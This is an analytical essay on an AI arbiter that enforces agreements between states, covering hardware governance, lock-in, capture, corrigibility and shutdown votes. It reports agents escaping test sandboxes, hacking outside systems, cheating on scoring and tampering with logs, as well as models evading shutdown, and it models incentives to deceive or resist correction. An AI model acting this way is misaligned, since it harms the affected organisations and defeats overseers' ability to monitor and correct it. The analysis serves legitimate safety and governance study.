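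Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement based only on verification to be more stable than one with enforced rules. If one state is caught cheating under a verification-only agreement, the other can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. Under enforced rules, a state that found a hidden software flaw could free its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, and then refuse to sign the fix. A superintelligent arbiter would be unusually good at finding such flaws, so it would matter what it did with them.

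The hardware also cannot determine what people do with a result. A search for weaknesses in a power grid's software looks the same on the chip whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. States that can make their own chips could gradually leave the system by producing ordinary ones, and small groups would always find some computing power outside it. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect the scheme to cover only the largest AI projects.

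The technology is still at an early stage. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large data centres by 2027, but they estimated that chips with built-in guarantees would displace older ones in advanced AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer started work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a similar estimate for chip-level monitoring, which would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. It also warns that relying on a single guarantee processor creates a single point of failure. Modified network cards could be added to existing machines sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a monitoring device that would not require the two sides to trust the same processor. Its components are all available or easy to build, but the device is still a concept.

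Governments have begun with the simpler step of tracking advanced chips. In December 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to track the location of its advanced chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track such chips and report suspected diversions. Congressional leaders agreed that month to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. These measures let one country watch for smuggling to another. They would give China no assurance about American data centres, and might make it warier of any tracking device in an American chip.

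### Agents that left their test environments

States could give an arbiter read-only access, but the limit would hold only if the arbiter could not bypass it or chose not to try. In 2026, several AI systems bypassed limits of this kind.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July test of several models' hacking skills, run with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated environment. The models reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

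OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly confined to its own sandbox, used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every problem in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs during that time.

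The accounts agree that the agents were trying to do well on the test but differ on why they needed Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in the company's datasets. METR concluded in August that they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

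According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security and dated the underlying behaviour to May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping from test environments. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

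OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. This is plausible, but it is the company's own judgment after the event. The outside investigation was also narrow. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report (reposted by beSpacific, 2026), and OpenAI had asked them to cover a single week, according to Fortune.

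Other developers had similar trouble. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it called for independent researchers to investigate or at least review the most serious ones.

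The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, on a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model had attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. A comparison of two models can't establish a trend, but this one doesn't support the hope that more capable systems will overstep less.

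The July agents were doing a hacking test with weakened safeguards, and nobody has reported that they had any other aim, so it would be a mistake to read these cases as attempts to seize power. An arbiter's designers could train it more carefully, keep every safeguard on and never reward it for breaking into systems.

Still, an arbiter could, like the July agents, have a question to answer and a barrier in the way. For example, it might have to find out whether B is hiding a data centre after B has refused it access to a military network. Its designers could not simply leave out the ability to hack, because the arbiter would need to recognise break-ins to protect itself from them. Nor could they assume that several copies of the arbiter would check each other, since hundreds of agents in separate sandboxes found a way to cooperate. An arbiter with administrative control would also already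 have the access that the July agents had to steal.

### Why the host becomes a target

Wherever the arbiter runs, some government will have a reason to attack the site. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If the bid succeeded, the rivals would be at that state's mercy, and if the state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals could secretly corrupt a training run, mount a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading AI powers are already in it, and that it could keep the peace if it deterred every state from making such a bid.

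An arbiter in A's territory might look to B like a bid of this kind. With the losses in the earlier example, B would prefer to attack if it thought there was more than a 20 per cent chance that A had secretly taken control of the arbiter or soon would. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain why even a nuclear-armed A might not deter B. B could hope that a limited strike on data centres and chip factories would lead only to a limited war, and a cyberattack might seem safer still. B would have to strike before the superintelligence was finished, so the most dangerous time would be while the arbiter was under construction.

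In "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states under MAIM may not see a rival's progress clearly enough to know when to act. They might miss a real bid for AI dominance or attack a harmless project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work" (2025), questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government considering a nuclear attack can be fairly sure what retaliation would do to it, but sabotage might only delay an AI project, especially if its owner has copied the model elsewhere. Nuclear deterrence also threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM may require a state to strike first, which could start the war MAIM was meant to prevent.

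These are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would keep the peace, but they do not make the arbiter's host safer. A government that cannot see what is happening in a data centre may attack it sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent and building them far from cities. The distance would save lives in an attack, but it would also make governments more willing to order one.

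Katzke and Futerman argue instead that states that understood this danger would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected others to. Aarne and Petrie suggest a gentler form of MAIM, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI hardware by refusing to renew its licences. B would then have a way to stop A's project without bombing anything, but A could also disable much of B's hardware.

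### One country or several

If country A hosted the arbiter alone, A would control the electricity, the building and the staff, and its courts could order the staff to hand over data. Country B would have to trust A not to misuse these powers. A might offer to let B's engineers guard the machines, but A's army could quickly remove the engineers.

A neutral country such as Switzerland would look less like a rival seeking dominance, but it would be less able to defend the site, and both A and B could put pressure on it by withholding chips or trade. Legal neutrality helps only if everything important stays in the neutral country. SWIFT, which carries messages between the world's banks, is a Belgian cooperative, but it kept copies of its data in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed payment records from the American data centre. Newspapers revealed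 this in 2006, and SWIFT later rearranged its data centres so that messages within Europe stayed there.

Hosting copies of the arbiter in several countries would make it harder to seize control of its rulings but easier to steal a copy. Suppose five countries each host a full copy, a ruling takes effect only if at least three copies issue it, and each site has a 5 per cent chance of capture over ten years. If the risks are independent, the chance that someone captures three or more sites and can dictate rulings is about 0.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single site. But the chance that someone captures at least one copy, and can study it for weaknesses or use it for their own purposes, rises from 5 per cent to about 23 per cent. Encryption that let the weights run only on approved chips would reduce this risk, though a thief might need to defeat the protection on only one chip.

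An attacker would also have to destroy three sites to prevent any further rulings. Using several hosts, including both A and B, therefore seems the least bad defence against a government that wants to seize or destroy the arbiter. It offers much less protection against a fault in the arbiter, because every copy would have the same fault.

### Noticing and stopping a fault

Hugging Face discovered the July break-in because it had its own records, its own engineers and the power to cancel credentials on its own systems. OpenAI, which ran the agents, found out later. If one AI had administered both companies' computers, it could have edited both companies' logs, suppressed the alerts and restored any access an engineer cancelled. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs show that a system may find it useful to alter the record just to get a good score, even if it has no plan to rule the world.

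A government would learn that an arbiter had gone wrong through satellite images, intelligence reports, military radar and messages from its own officials, nearly all of which pass through computers. To stop the arbiter, it would need to reach the right people, give them orders they could recognise as genuine and shut off power or network connections, many of which also depend on software. An arbiter with full control of computing could therefore fail while officials' screens still looked normal. This might happen without any intent to deceive. For example, if the arbiter mistook a correct warning for an enemy forgery, it would block the warning as part of its job.

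States could keep some computers permanently outside the arbiter's reach, but someone might use those computers to train a rival AI. Petrie and colleagues mention a rule that would ease this problem, under which chips in small groups with slow outside connections could always run any program. A few thousand such groups could store duplicate logs, check satellite data and carry emergency orders, but could not train a large model together. A and B would have to build this separate network and train people to use it before giving the arbiter any control, because afterwards the arbiter would be inspecting the chips used to build the network.

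## How a mistaken arbiter could become permanent

A separate emergency network is useful only while people maintain it and remember its purpose. After a few generations of peace they might do neither, but the arbiter would not age or forget. In "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do people's intellectual work could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They use "lock-in" to mean that an institution or a set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. They argue that lock-in would be technically feasible but leave open whether anyone will bring it about.

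### The argument, premise by premise

Human institutions decay because rulers die, their heirs want different things, officials reinterpret old laws, and rebels or foreign armies eventually attack. The lock-in argument gives a reason each of these might stop.

The argument assumes that goals can be stored digitally. A written constitution leaves out most of what its drafters thought, but a saved AI system contains its whole way of judging cases. If people later disagree about what a rule means, they can run the original system and ask it.

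Digital files can also be copied exactly. Suppose a file of a trillion bits holds the arbiter's goals, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year. A single copy would pick up about a million errors a year. If operators keep seven copies and once a year reset every bit to the value held by most of them, an error survives only when at least four copies have the same bit flipped in the same year. That would be expected about once every 29 billion years, roughly twice the age of the universe. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so a faulty update sent to all seven could still corrupt them all.

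A system in use may change through damage or experience, so the argument's next premise is that it can be restored from backups. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a regime that takes a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Someone also has to notice the change, so the argument also includes checks against drift. Copies of the original could test the working system on old cases and report any difference.

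The last premise is that no outside rival can overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself.

They also assume that people can build AI that faithfully pursues a chosen goal. A mistaken arbiter could become permanent even if people can't do this, as long as its goal is stable. Copying and backups preserve an unintended goal just as well as one that everybody approved.

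The designers of an enforcing arbiter would have good reasons to supply all five premises, none of which involves a wish for permanence.

| Premise | Why A and B would ask for it |
|---|---|
| Goals stored digitally | Both can inspect the arbiter before they accept it |
| Exact copying | Hosts in several countries run the same arbiter |
| Restoration from backups | Neither state gains by tampering with a copy |
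| Checks against drift | Both can confirm that it is still the arbiter they approved |
| No outside rival | It can stop the stronger state from breaking the agreement |

An AI mediator could have the first four of these properties too, but only an enforcing arbiter needs the fifth.

### A goal with a mistake in it

Suppose the founders tell the arbiter to stop armed attacks across borders. Few governments would object to that in principle. In December 1978 Vietnam invaded Cambodia, and within weeks it drove out the Khmer Rouge, under whose rule well over a million Cambodians had died. An arbiter with this goal would have stopped both the invasion and the Khmer Rouge raids into Vietnam that helped provoke it, leaving the regime free to keep killing its own citizens.

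A very intelligent arbiter might work out that the founders would have wanted an exception to a rule. But the checks against drift only compare the working system with the stored one, and do not test whether either is right. If the arbiter began to make exceptions, the checks would report a fault, and the operators or the arbiter's own copies would restore the version that made none. A safeguard against corruption can therefore also prevent improvement, and the designers would have to decide in advance how the arbiter should distinguish improvement from corruption.

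### Borders and constitutions

An arbiter could also carry out its founders' wishes perfectly and preserve an injustice they accepted. In 1945 about 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, lived in territories that did not govern themselves. An arbiter built that year to protect existing borders would have defended France's hold on Algeria, which was legally part of France, and might have cut off weapons to the Algerian rebels. France could still have agreed to leave, but it would have had less reason to do so with its borders guaranteed.

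In 1964 African governments pledged to respect the borders they had inherited at independence, although colonial powers had drawn many of them with little regard for the inhabitants. The governments feared that reopening one border would reopen them all, and the pledge probably prevented some wars. It also left room for exceptions, and Eritrea and South Sudan later became independent. An arbiter that applied the pledge literally would have blocked independence for both unless the parent state consented.

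MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that countries have often turned a temporary technological lead into a lasting one by seizing land. Russia grew fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and the modern state still benefits from that territory. If the arbiter enforced the borders that existed on its first day, A and B would both want to seize land before then. With the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, holding an extra tenth of the disputed territory permanently is worth 0.1 / 0.05 = 2, or twice what the whole territory yields in a year. A could rationally fight a destructive war for that. An earlier cut-off date would remove this motive, but A and B would have to agree on the date, which would be another dispute about the baseline.

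The arbiter's own charter could become as fixed as the borders. MacAskill and Moorhouse see two ways a global government could form. One country or coalition could become stronger than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger joint institutions because technology is changing too fast for them to manage separately. An enforcing arbiter would be an example of the second. They argue that a world constitution could last an extremely long time, because AI would help to preserve it and the global government would have no other states to compete with.

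Competition between states can help end a regime that was meant to be permanent. East Germany's constitution, as amended in 1974, declared the country allied with the Soviet Union "for ever and irrevocably", but the state was gone by 1990. Its citizens could compare it with a richer Germany next door and escape there, Soviet leaders declined to send tanks, and the security forces in Leipzig did not fire on the crowds. Under a world constitution, there would be no country next door, and machines programmed to enforce the text would use force even where the security forces in Leipzig did not.

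Amendment clauses help only if people can use them. If a change needed the consent of all 193 members of the United Nations, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, it would still pass only about 14 per cent of the time. The founders might also draft the arbiter's charter in a hurry, with little time to find its mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate rapid technological change by imagining the last century at ten times the speed. At that pace, the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would all have appeared within eight months.

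### Capture by a small group

The people who run the arbiter might also seize control of it, even if its goal is sound and its charter is fair. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but members of the elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days. If AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials, a handful of people, or even one, might be able to take power.

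Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally instead of to the law. A developer could build in a secret loyalty, which might then spread as each generation of AI helps build the next. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

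An arbiter's chief administrator might persuade member states that one person needs authority to give it orders in emergencies. An engineer might hide a trigger in its training data. Or the staff who maintain it might use a spare copy without the usual restrictions to plan how to take over the other copies. Anthropic's guidelines for its model Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, count an illegitimate seizure of power with AI among the most catastrophic outcomes, and they include Anthropic and its employees among the people who might attempt it.

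A group that takes over a working arbiter has to defeat the backups and the checks against drift. If a group corrupts the arbiter before its first day, those safeguards preserve the corruption, because the original version is already loyal to the group and every later restoration brings that loyalty back. The inspection network would also be useful to such a group. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that surveillance and reliable lie detection could help a government find dissenters, though they add that the same tools could expose people plotting a coup.

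Joint control by A and B would make capture harder while they remain rivals, since each would watch the other's appointees. But a few officials from both countries might have more in common with each other than with their own citizens, and together they could rule both countries.

### Faults and repairs

How much any of this matters depends on how quickly people could put it right. Let e be the probability that a sound arbiter develops a serious fault in a given year, whether in its goal or through capture, and let c be the probability that people repair a faulty one in a given year. Call the long-run share of time spent under a fault p. Faults begin at the rate (1 − p)e and end at the rate pc. Over a long period these must balance, so

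(1 − p)e = pc, and therefore p = e/(e + c).

If e is 1 per cent, the results for different repair rates are as follows.

| Annual chance of repair, c | Average wait for repair | Share of time under a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 2% |
| 10% | 10 years | 9% |
| 1% | 100 years | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 91% |

The share of time an arbiter is faulty depends only on the ratio of e to c. An arbiter with a 10 per cent chance of developing a fault each year and a 50 per cent chance of repair is faulty about 17 per cent of the time. If both chances are 0.1 per cent, it is faulty half the time, even though it develops faults far less often. Designers who made an arbiter ten times more reliable by making it twenty times harder to change would therefore increase the share of time it is faulty.

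Governments would have little warning in the early years. In the bottom row of the table, an arbiter that starts without a fault has a chance below 10 per cent of being at fault after ten years, and about 39 per cent after fifty. Governments that judged the arbiter on its first decade would probably be satisfied with it, and might by then have dismantled the armies and inspectorates they would later need.

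The chance of repair could also fall over time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, argues that institutions that only react to public outrage lose the experts who can think far ahead, and with them the capacity to contest how they are governed. If the chance of repair fell from 50 to 5 per cent as people with the right skills retired, the share of time under a fault would rise from 2 to 17 per cent, with no change in the arbiter itself.

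Constant probabilities are a simplification. Most importantly, they ignore that some faults prevent their own repair. For example, an arbiter controlled by a dictator will resist attempts to free it. Suppose faults arise at 1 per cent a year and people usually fix them within a couple of years, but one fault in a hundred is beyond repair. The chance of being stuck with an irreparable fault is about 9 per cent after 1,000 years, over 60 per cent after 10,000, and eventually close to certain. The formula also measures how long faults last but not how much harm they do, so a two-day fault that destroys a city barely affects the result.

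Nobody knows the values of e or c for a machine that doesn't exist, but the calculation shows that a government needs evidence about both. It is not enough for a developer to show that the arbiter rarely goes wrong.

### Reasons to doubt that it would last

The whole argument is disputed, even by some who take it seriously. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that his case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He could cite only some informal notes by Riedel. Riedel's paper with Finnveden and Shulman, published the next year, is much more thorough, but it is still an argument about what technology would allow, and there is no locked-in institution to study.

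A mistaken arbiter might not be permanent, because a system that learns may not keep its goals. A reader commenting on the online version of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of MacAskill's work, objected that the power to modify oneself and to design new beings should lead to instability. That seems right for an arbiter that keeps learning, since new knowledge can change what it takes a word like "attack" to mean. Its designers could stop it from learning, but it would then fall behind as A and B invented new weapons, and might lose its supremacy. Both possibilities weaken the case for lock-in, although the possibility of drift is not very reassuring, because a good arbiter can drift too.

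Evidence from current models is mixed on whether an arbiter's mistaken goal could be locked in. Trhlik and colleagues found that how much of one outcome a model will trade for another depends on the writing task, so today's systems may not have a goal precise enough to lock in. But Anthropic's "sleeper agent" models kept a planted behaviour through training meant to remove it. Copying a current model might therefore preserve inconsistent judgments along with a few behaviours that are very hard to remove.

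Central control may also provoke resistance. In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, Morris (2025) argues that autonomy is a basic property of thinking systems, from slime moulds to economies, and that it inherently resists containment. Morris is concerned with human control over AI, but if the principle is general, it should also apply to an AI's control over humans and any other AI systems they still have. The framework is theoretical and untested. Even if people always resist, they have usually needed defecting soldiers or foreign help to win, and an arbiter with its own machines and no rivals would deny them both. They would have a better chance if the arbiter still depended on people to run its power stations and chip factories.

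An unexpected event may break any order, however well defended. An arbiter with a 0.1 per cent chance of collapse each year would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, its annual risk would have to be below about one in 1.4 million, and it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that. This is a good objection to the longest forecasts, but it matters much less to someone born under a bad arbiter, which would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next century at the same 0.1 per cent annual risk. Its collapse might not make people freer either, if A and B had given up their own defences and suddenly had to rearm in fear of each other.

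MacAskill takes lock-in more seriously than most, but in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a paper from Forethought, the research group where he works, he says he is not confident that the events that would cause it will occur. He expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning the spread between how well and how badly things might turn out, to shrink by about a third this century. His summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists institutions enforced by AI among the possible causes of lock-in.

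### Whether some things should be permanent

If an arbiter could guarantee that no state would ever again use nuclear weapons, most people would probably want the guarantee to last, though they would not want a tyranny to last. Leaving states as they are can also end in permanent loss, so one cannot reject an arbiter merely because its failure might be irreversible. Suppose, using invented figures, that rivalry between states carries a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a war from which civilisation never recovers. Over a century, the chance of such a war is 39 per cent. If an arbiter prevented all such wars but had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny that no one could remove, the chance of that tyranny over a century would be 9.5 per cent. If the yearly chance of tyranny were 1 per cent, the chance over a century would be 63 per cent, and the arbiter would be the greater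 risk.

Rivalry may become more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full exchange with today's arsenals, but would become much more likely if an AI-driven industrial boom let states build arsenals many times larger. They also warn that competition rewards whichever country takes the most shortcuts on safety, and pushes more careful countries to lower their standards. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose any ability to restrain AI as chips spread, training methods improve and developers release dangerous models. Governments might pass this point of no return without noticing.

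Anthropic says in its guidelines that it is "reasonably optimistic" about a future with highly advanced technology and a balance of power roughly like today's. This is an opinion, not a finding, but it is a reminder that the alternative to an arbiter is not necessarily war.

The case for good lock-in is strongest for narrow rules. A writer in Prospect asks what would happen if people fought to lock in principles that turned out to be profoundly flawed. A ban on nuclear war seems less likely to prove flawed than a whole legal order, because people with very different values can support it. It could still go wrong in ways the founders did not foresee. Scientists have studied using nuclear explosives to deflect an asteroid, and an arbiter that enforced an absolute ban on such explosives might block an attempt to do so. If the founders allowed an exception, somebody would have to keep some of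 the weapons and decide when the exception applied.

MacAskill has argued for postponing such choices. In passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says it would be worth spending many centuries working out what a good society is before doing anything irreversible, and he favours political experiments and preventing even small lock-ins. States on the edge of war can't wait that long, but they could make the rule against nuclear war as durable as they like while keeping the power to replace the machine that applies it. Barnett recommends measures that cost little now and leave governments able to restrain AI later. An enforcing arbiter that nobody could replace would remove that option.

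## Correcting the arbiter and holding someone responsible

If governments keep the power to replace an arbiter, the state most eager to use it will usually be the one the arbiter has just ruled against. If state A can switch the arbiter off alone, it can invade state B and stop the arbiter before it responds. But if nobody can switch it off, a mistaken ruling against A stands even when everyone sees the mistake. National courts avoid this dilemma because they can be reformed by a legislature far stronger than any convicted thief, and the thief has no power to abolish them. A and B have no such legislature above them.

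Even simple off switches need rules about their use. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the law has to settle who may stop a system, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without anyone pressing the emergency button, and he later died. But pressing the button without cause can injure other riders. People could make either mistake with an arbiter's off switch, and the arbiter might also resist being shut down.

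One government has already cut off access to AI models in other countries. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, but Anthropic called the method narrow and already known. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic blocked the method. If A hosted the arbiter, a similar order from A's government could suddenly remove B's protection.

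### Why obedience is hard to specify

An off switch is useful only if the arbiter lets people press it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it changes itself or builds new systems. They expect most goals to give a system reason to resist correction. An arbiter built to prevent wars will prevent fewer of them once someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody designed it to value its own survival.

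Designers could try to remove that reason by rewarding the arbiter for shutting down when ordered, but they would have to get the size of the reward right. In Soares and colleagues' model, the AI acts, people either press the shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. Suppose the arbiter's work is worth 10 to it if nobody presses the button, and there is an even chance that somebody will. Misleading the governments would cut that chance to 10 per cent but reduce the value of the work to 9. If shutting down on command is worth c, the arbiter can expect 5 + 0.5c from honesty and 8.1 + 0.1c from deception, so it will deceive them whenever c is below 7.75. If it could instead raise the chance to 90 per cent with the same loss of value, perhaps by frightening the governments, it would do so whenever c was above 10.25.

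Any reward between those figures is safe in this example. But if manipulation lowers the AI's payoff by only 0.01, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.98 and 10.00. A superintelligent arbiter would probably lose little through manipulation, so its designers would have to match the reward almost exactly to the value of its work, which would change from case to case. Soares and colleagues consider setting the two equal, which makes the AI indifferent to whether the button is pressed. However, an indifferent AI has no reason to repair a broken button or ensure that the systems it builds obey one. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes the AI's decision to obey from whether it and any subagents have actually shut down. This matters because an arbiter could turn itself off and leave ten thousand drones on patrol.

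*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves results for a wider range of agents. Under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later, and governments would want a patient arbiter. Suppose the arbiter values each year of its work at 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, it values its whole future at 20 and would give up as much as 0.2 to reduce the risk of permanent shutdown by one percentage point. With a discount factor of 0.999, it values its future at 1,000 and would give up as much as 10, the value of ten years of its work.

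Later work has narrowed the possible solutions without settling on one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all the requirements of Soares and colleagues across a broad class of problems where the AI can tamper with its reward. Designers might still use separate goals and rank obedience first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a demanding test, under which blocking a shutdown order must always be an inferior choice. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for making an AI accept updates whatever its goal, which would suit an arbiter whose founders are unsure they have chosen the right goal.

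Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the difficulty is overstated. He argues that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An AI that cared about human wishes could do the same, and could take an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would be disastrous.

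He also finds the experiments inconclusive. In the most thorough, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), the three most capable of thirteen models evaded a shutdown script in 88 to 95 per cent of trials and went on solving maths problems. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, although Grok 4 resisted 72 per cent of the time. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to shut themselves down, all three complied. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to insert shutdown requests at different points in existing tests of software work.

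Thorstad's argument is persuasive when the person making the request has no reason to lie, but an arbiter would mostly get such requests from governments losing their cases. Those governments would also know less than the arbiter. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that an AI trying to serve a human, but unsure what the human wants, will accept shutdown, though it may not when information is incomplete.

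Another approach is to make an AI neutral about how long it operates. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid without favouring longer games over shorter ones. Thorstad objects that such an agent will often let a game end early even when it could collect far more coins by continuing. An arbiter with this neutrality might also fail to defend itself when B attacked its data centres. It has to resist an offender trying to disable it but obey a proper order, so it must be able to identify which orders are proper.

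### A vote to stop

States could settle that question with a vote. Suppose five states each have a vote, and the arbiter must stop an action if enough of them vote to stop it. When the action is rightful, the offender and one ally always vote to stop it, and each of the other three states does so by mistake with probability 0.1. When the action is wrongful, two states benefit from it and abstain, and each of the other three recognises the error with probability 0.8. The victim of the wrongful action has no vote.

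| Votes needed | Rightful actions blocked | Wrongful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 90% |
| Three | 27% | 51% |
| Four | 3% | 0% |

With a threshold of three, the offender and its ally can obstruct a justified action if at least one of the three disinterested states votes mistakenly, which has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, chance of happening. Stopping a wrongful action requires all three disinterested states to recognise the error, and the chance of that is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. Raising the threshold to four would nearly end the obstruction, but it would stop no wrongful actions, because only three states would ever vote against one. If the victim held one of those three keys, only the other two states would need persuading, and a threshold of three would stop 64 per cent of wrongful actions.

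Excluding interested states would work better in theory. If only the three disinterested states could vote, and two votes were enough to block an action, they would block 3 per cent of rightful actions and 90 per cent of wrongful ones. But somebody would have to decide which states were interested, and A would surely call every critic an ally of B. Adding keyholders would also help. With nine keyholders, the same number of interested states and a threshold of five, the vote would block 3 per cent of rightful actions and 85 per cent of wrongful ones. These figures assume that the states make mistakes independently, which would not be true if they all relied on the arbiter for their intelligence.

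The arbiter's obedience also cannot depend on persuasion. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that its action is right, and then learns only that the five states have voted to stop it under a threshold of three. Since such votes often block rightful actions, it should still be 91 per cent sure. An arbiter that obeyed only when an order changed its mind would carry on, so its designers would have to make it obey valid votes even when it had good reason to think them mistaken.

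The states would also need a way to carry out a vote to halt the arbiter. Perez had two language models classify some 1,200 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. In cases involving physical harm or AI agents, the technical means to stop the system were mainly what was missing. He also surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart. Those gaps would be dangerous for an arbiter, because halting it at one site might leave it running at another, and a sudden stop could switch off its interceptors while missiles were in the air. The states would also need a threshold for restarting it, or one successful vote to halt it could end the arrangement permanently.

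### Delays, appeals and expiry dates

Delaying enforcement gives people time to find a mistake. If each day of scrutiny has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a wrong ruling, a week has a 79 per cent chance. But in a week an invading army might reach B's capital, so delays suit sanctions and punishment better than defence. The length of the delay could depend on how many states object. One state might be able to delay enforcement by two days, and three states by a month, which would limit how much time an offender could gain alone.

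Appeals are less useful here than in national courts, because the appeal judges may be worse than the arbiter. Suppose the arbiter is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and a human panel corrects 80 per cent of those errors but also overturns 10 per cent of the correct rulings. The final error rate is then 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 10.5 per cent, about twice what it was without an appeal. The panel reduces the error rate only if it overturns fewer than about 4 per cent of correct rulings. Even a panel that overturns more could be worth having as protection against a corrupted arbiter, whose error rate might be far above 5 per cent. A second copy of the arbiter would avoid the human panel's mistakes, but it wouldn't catch any errors that both copies make.

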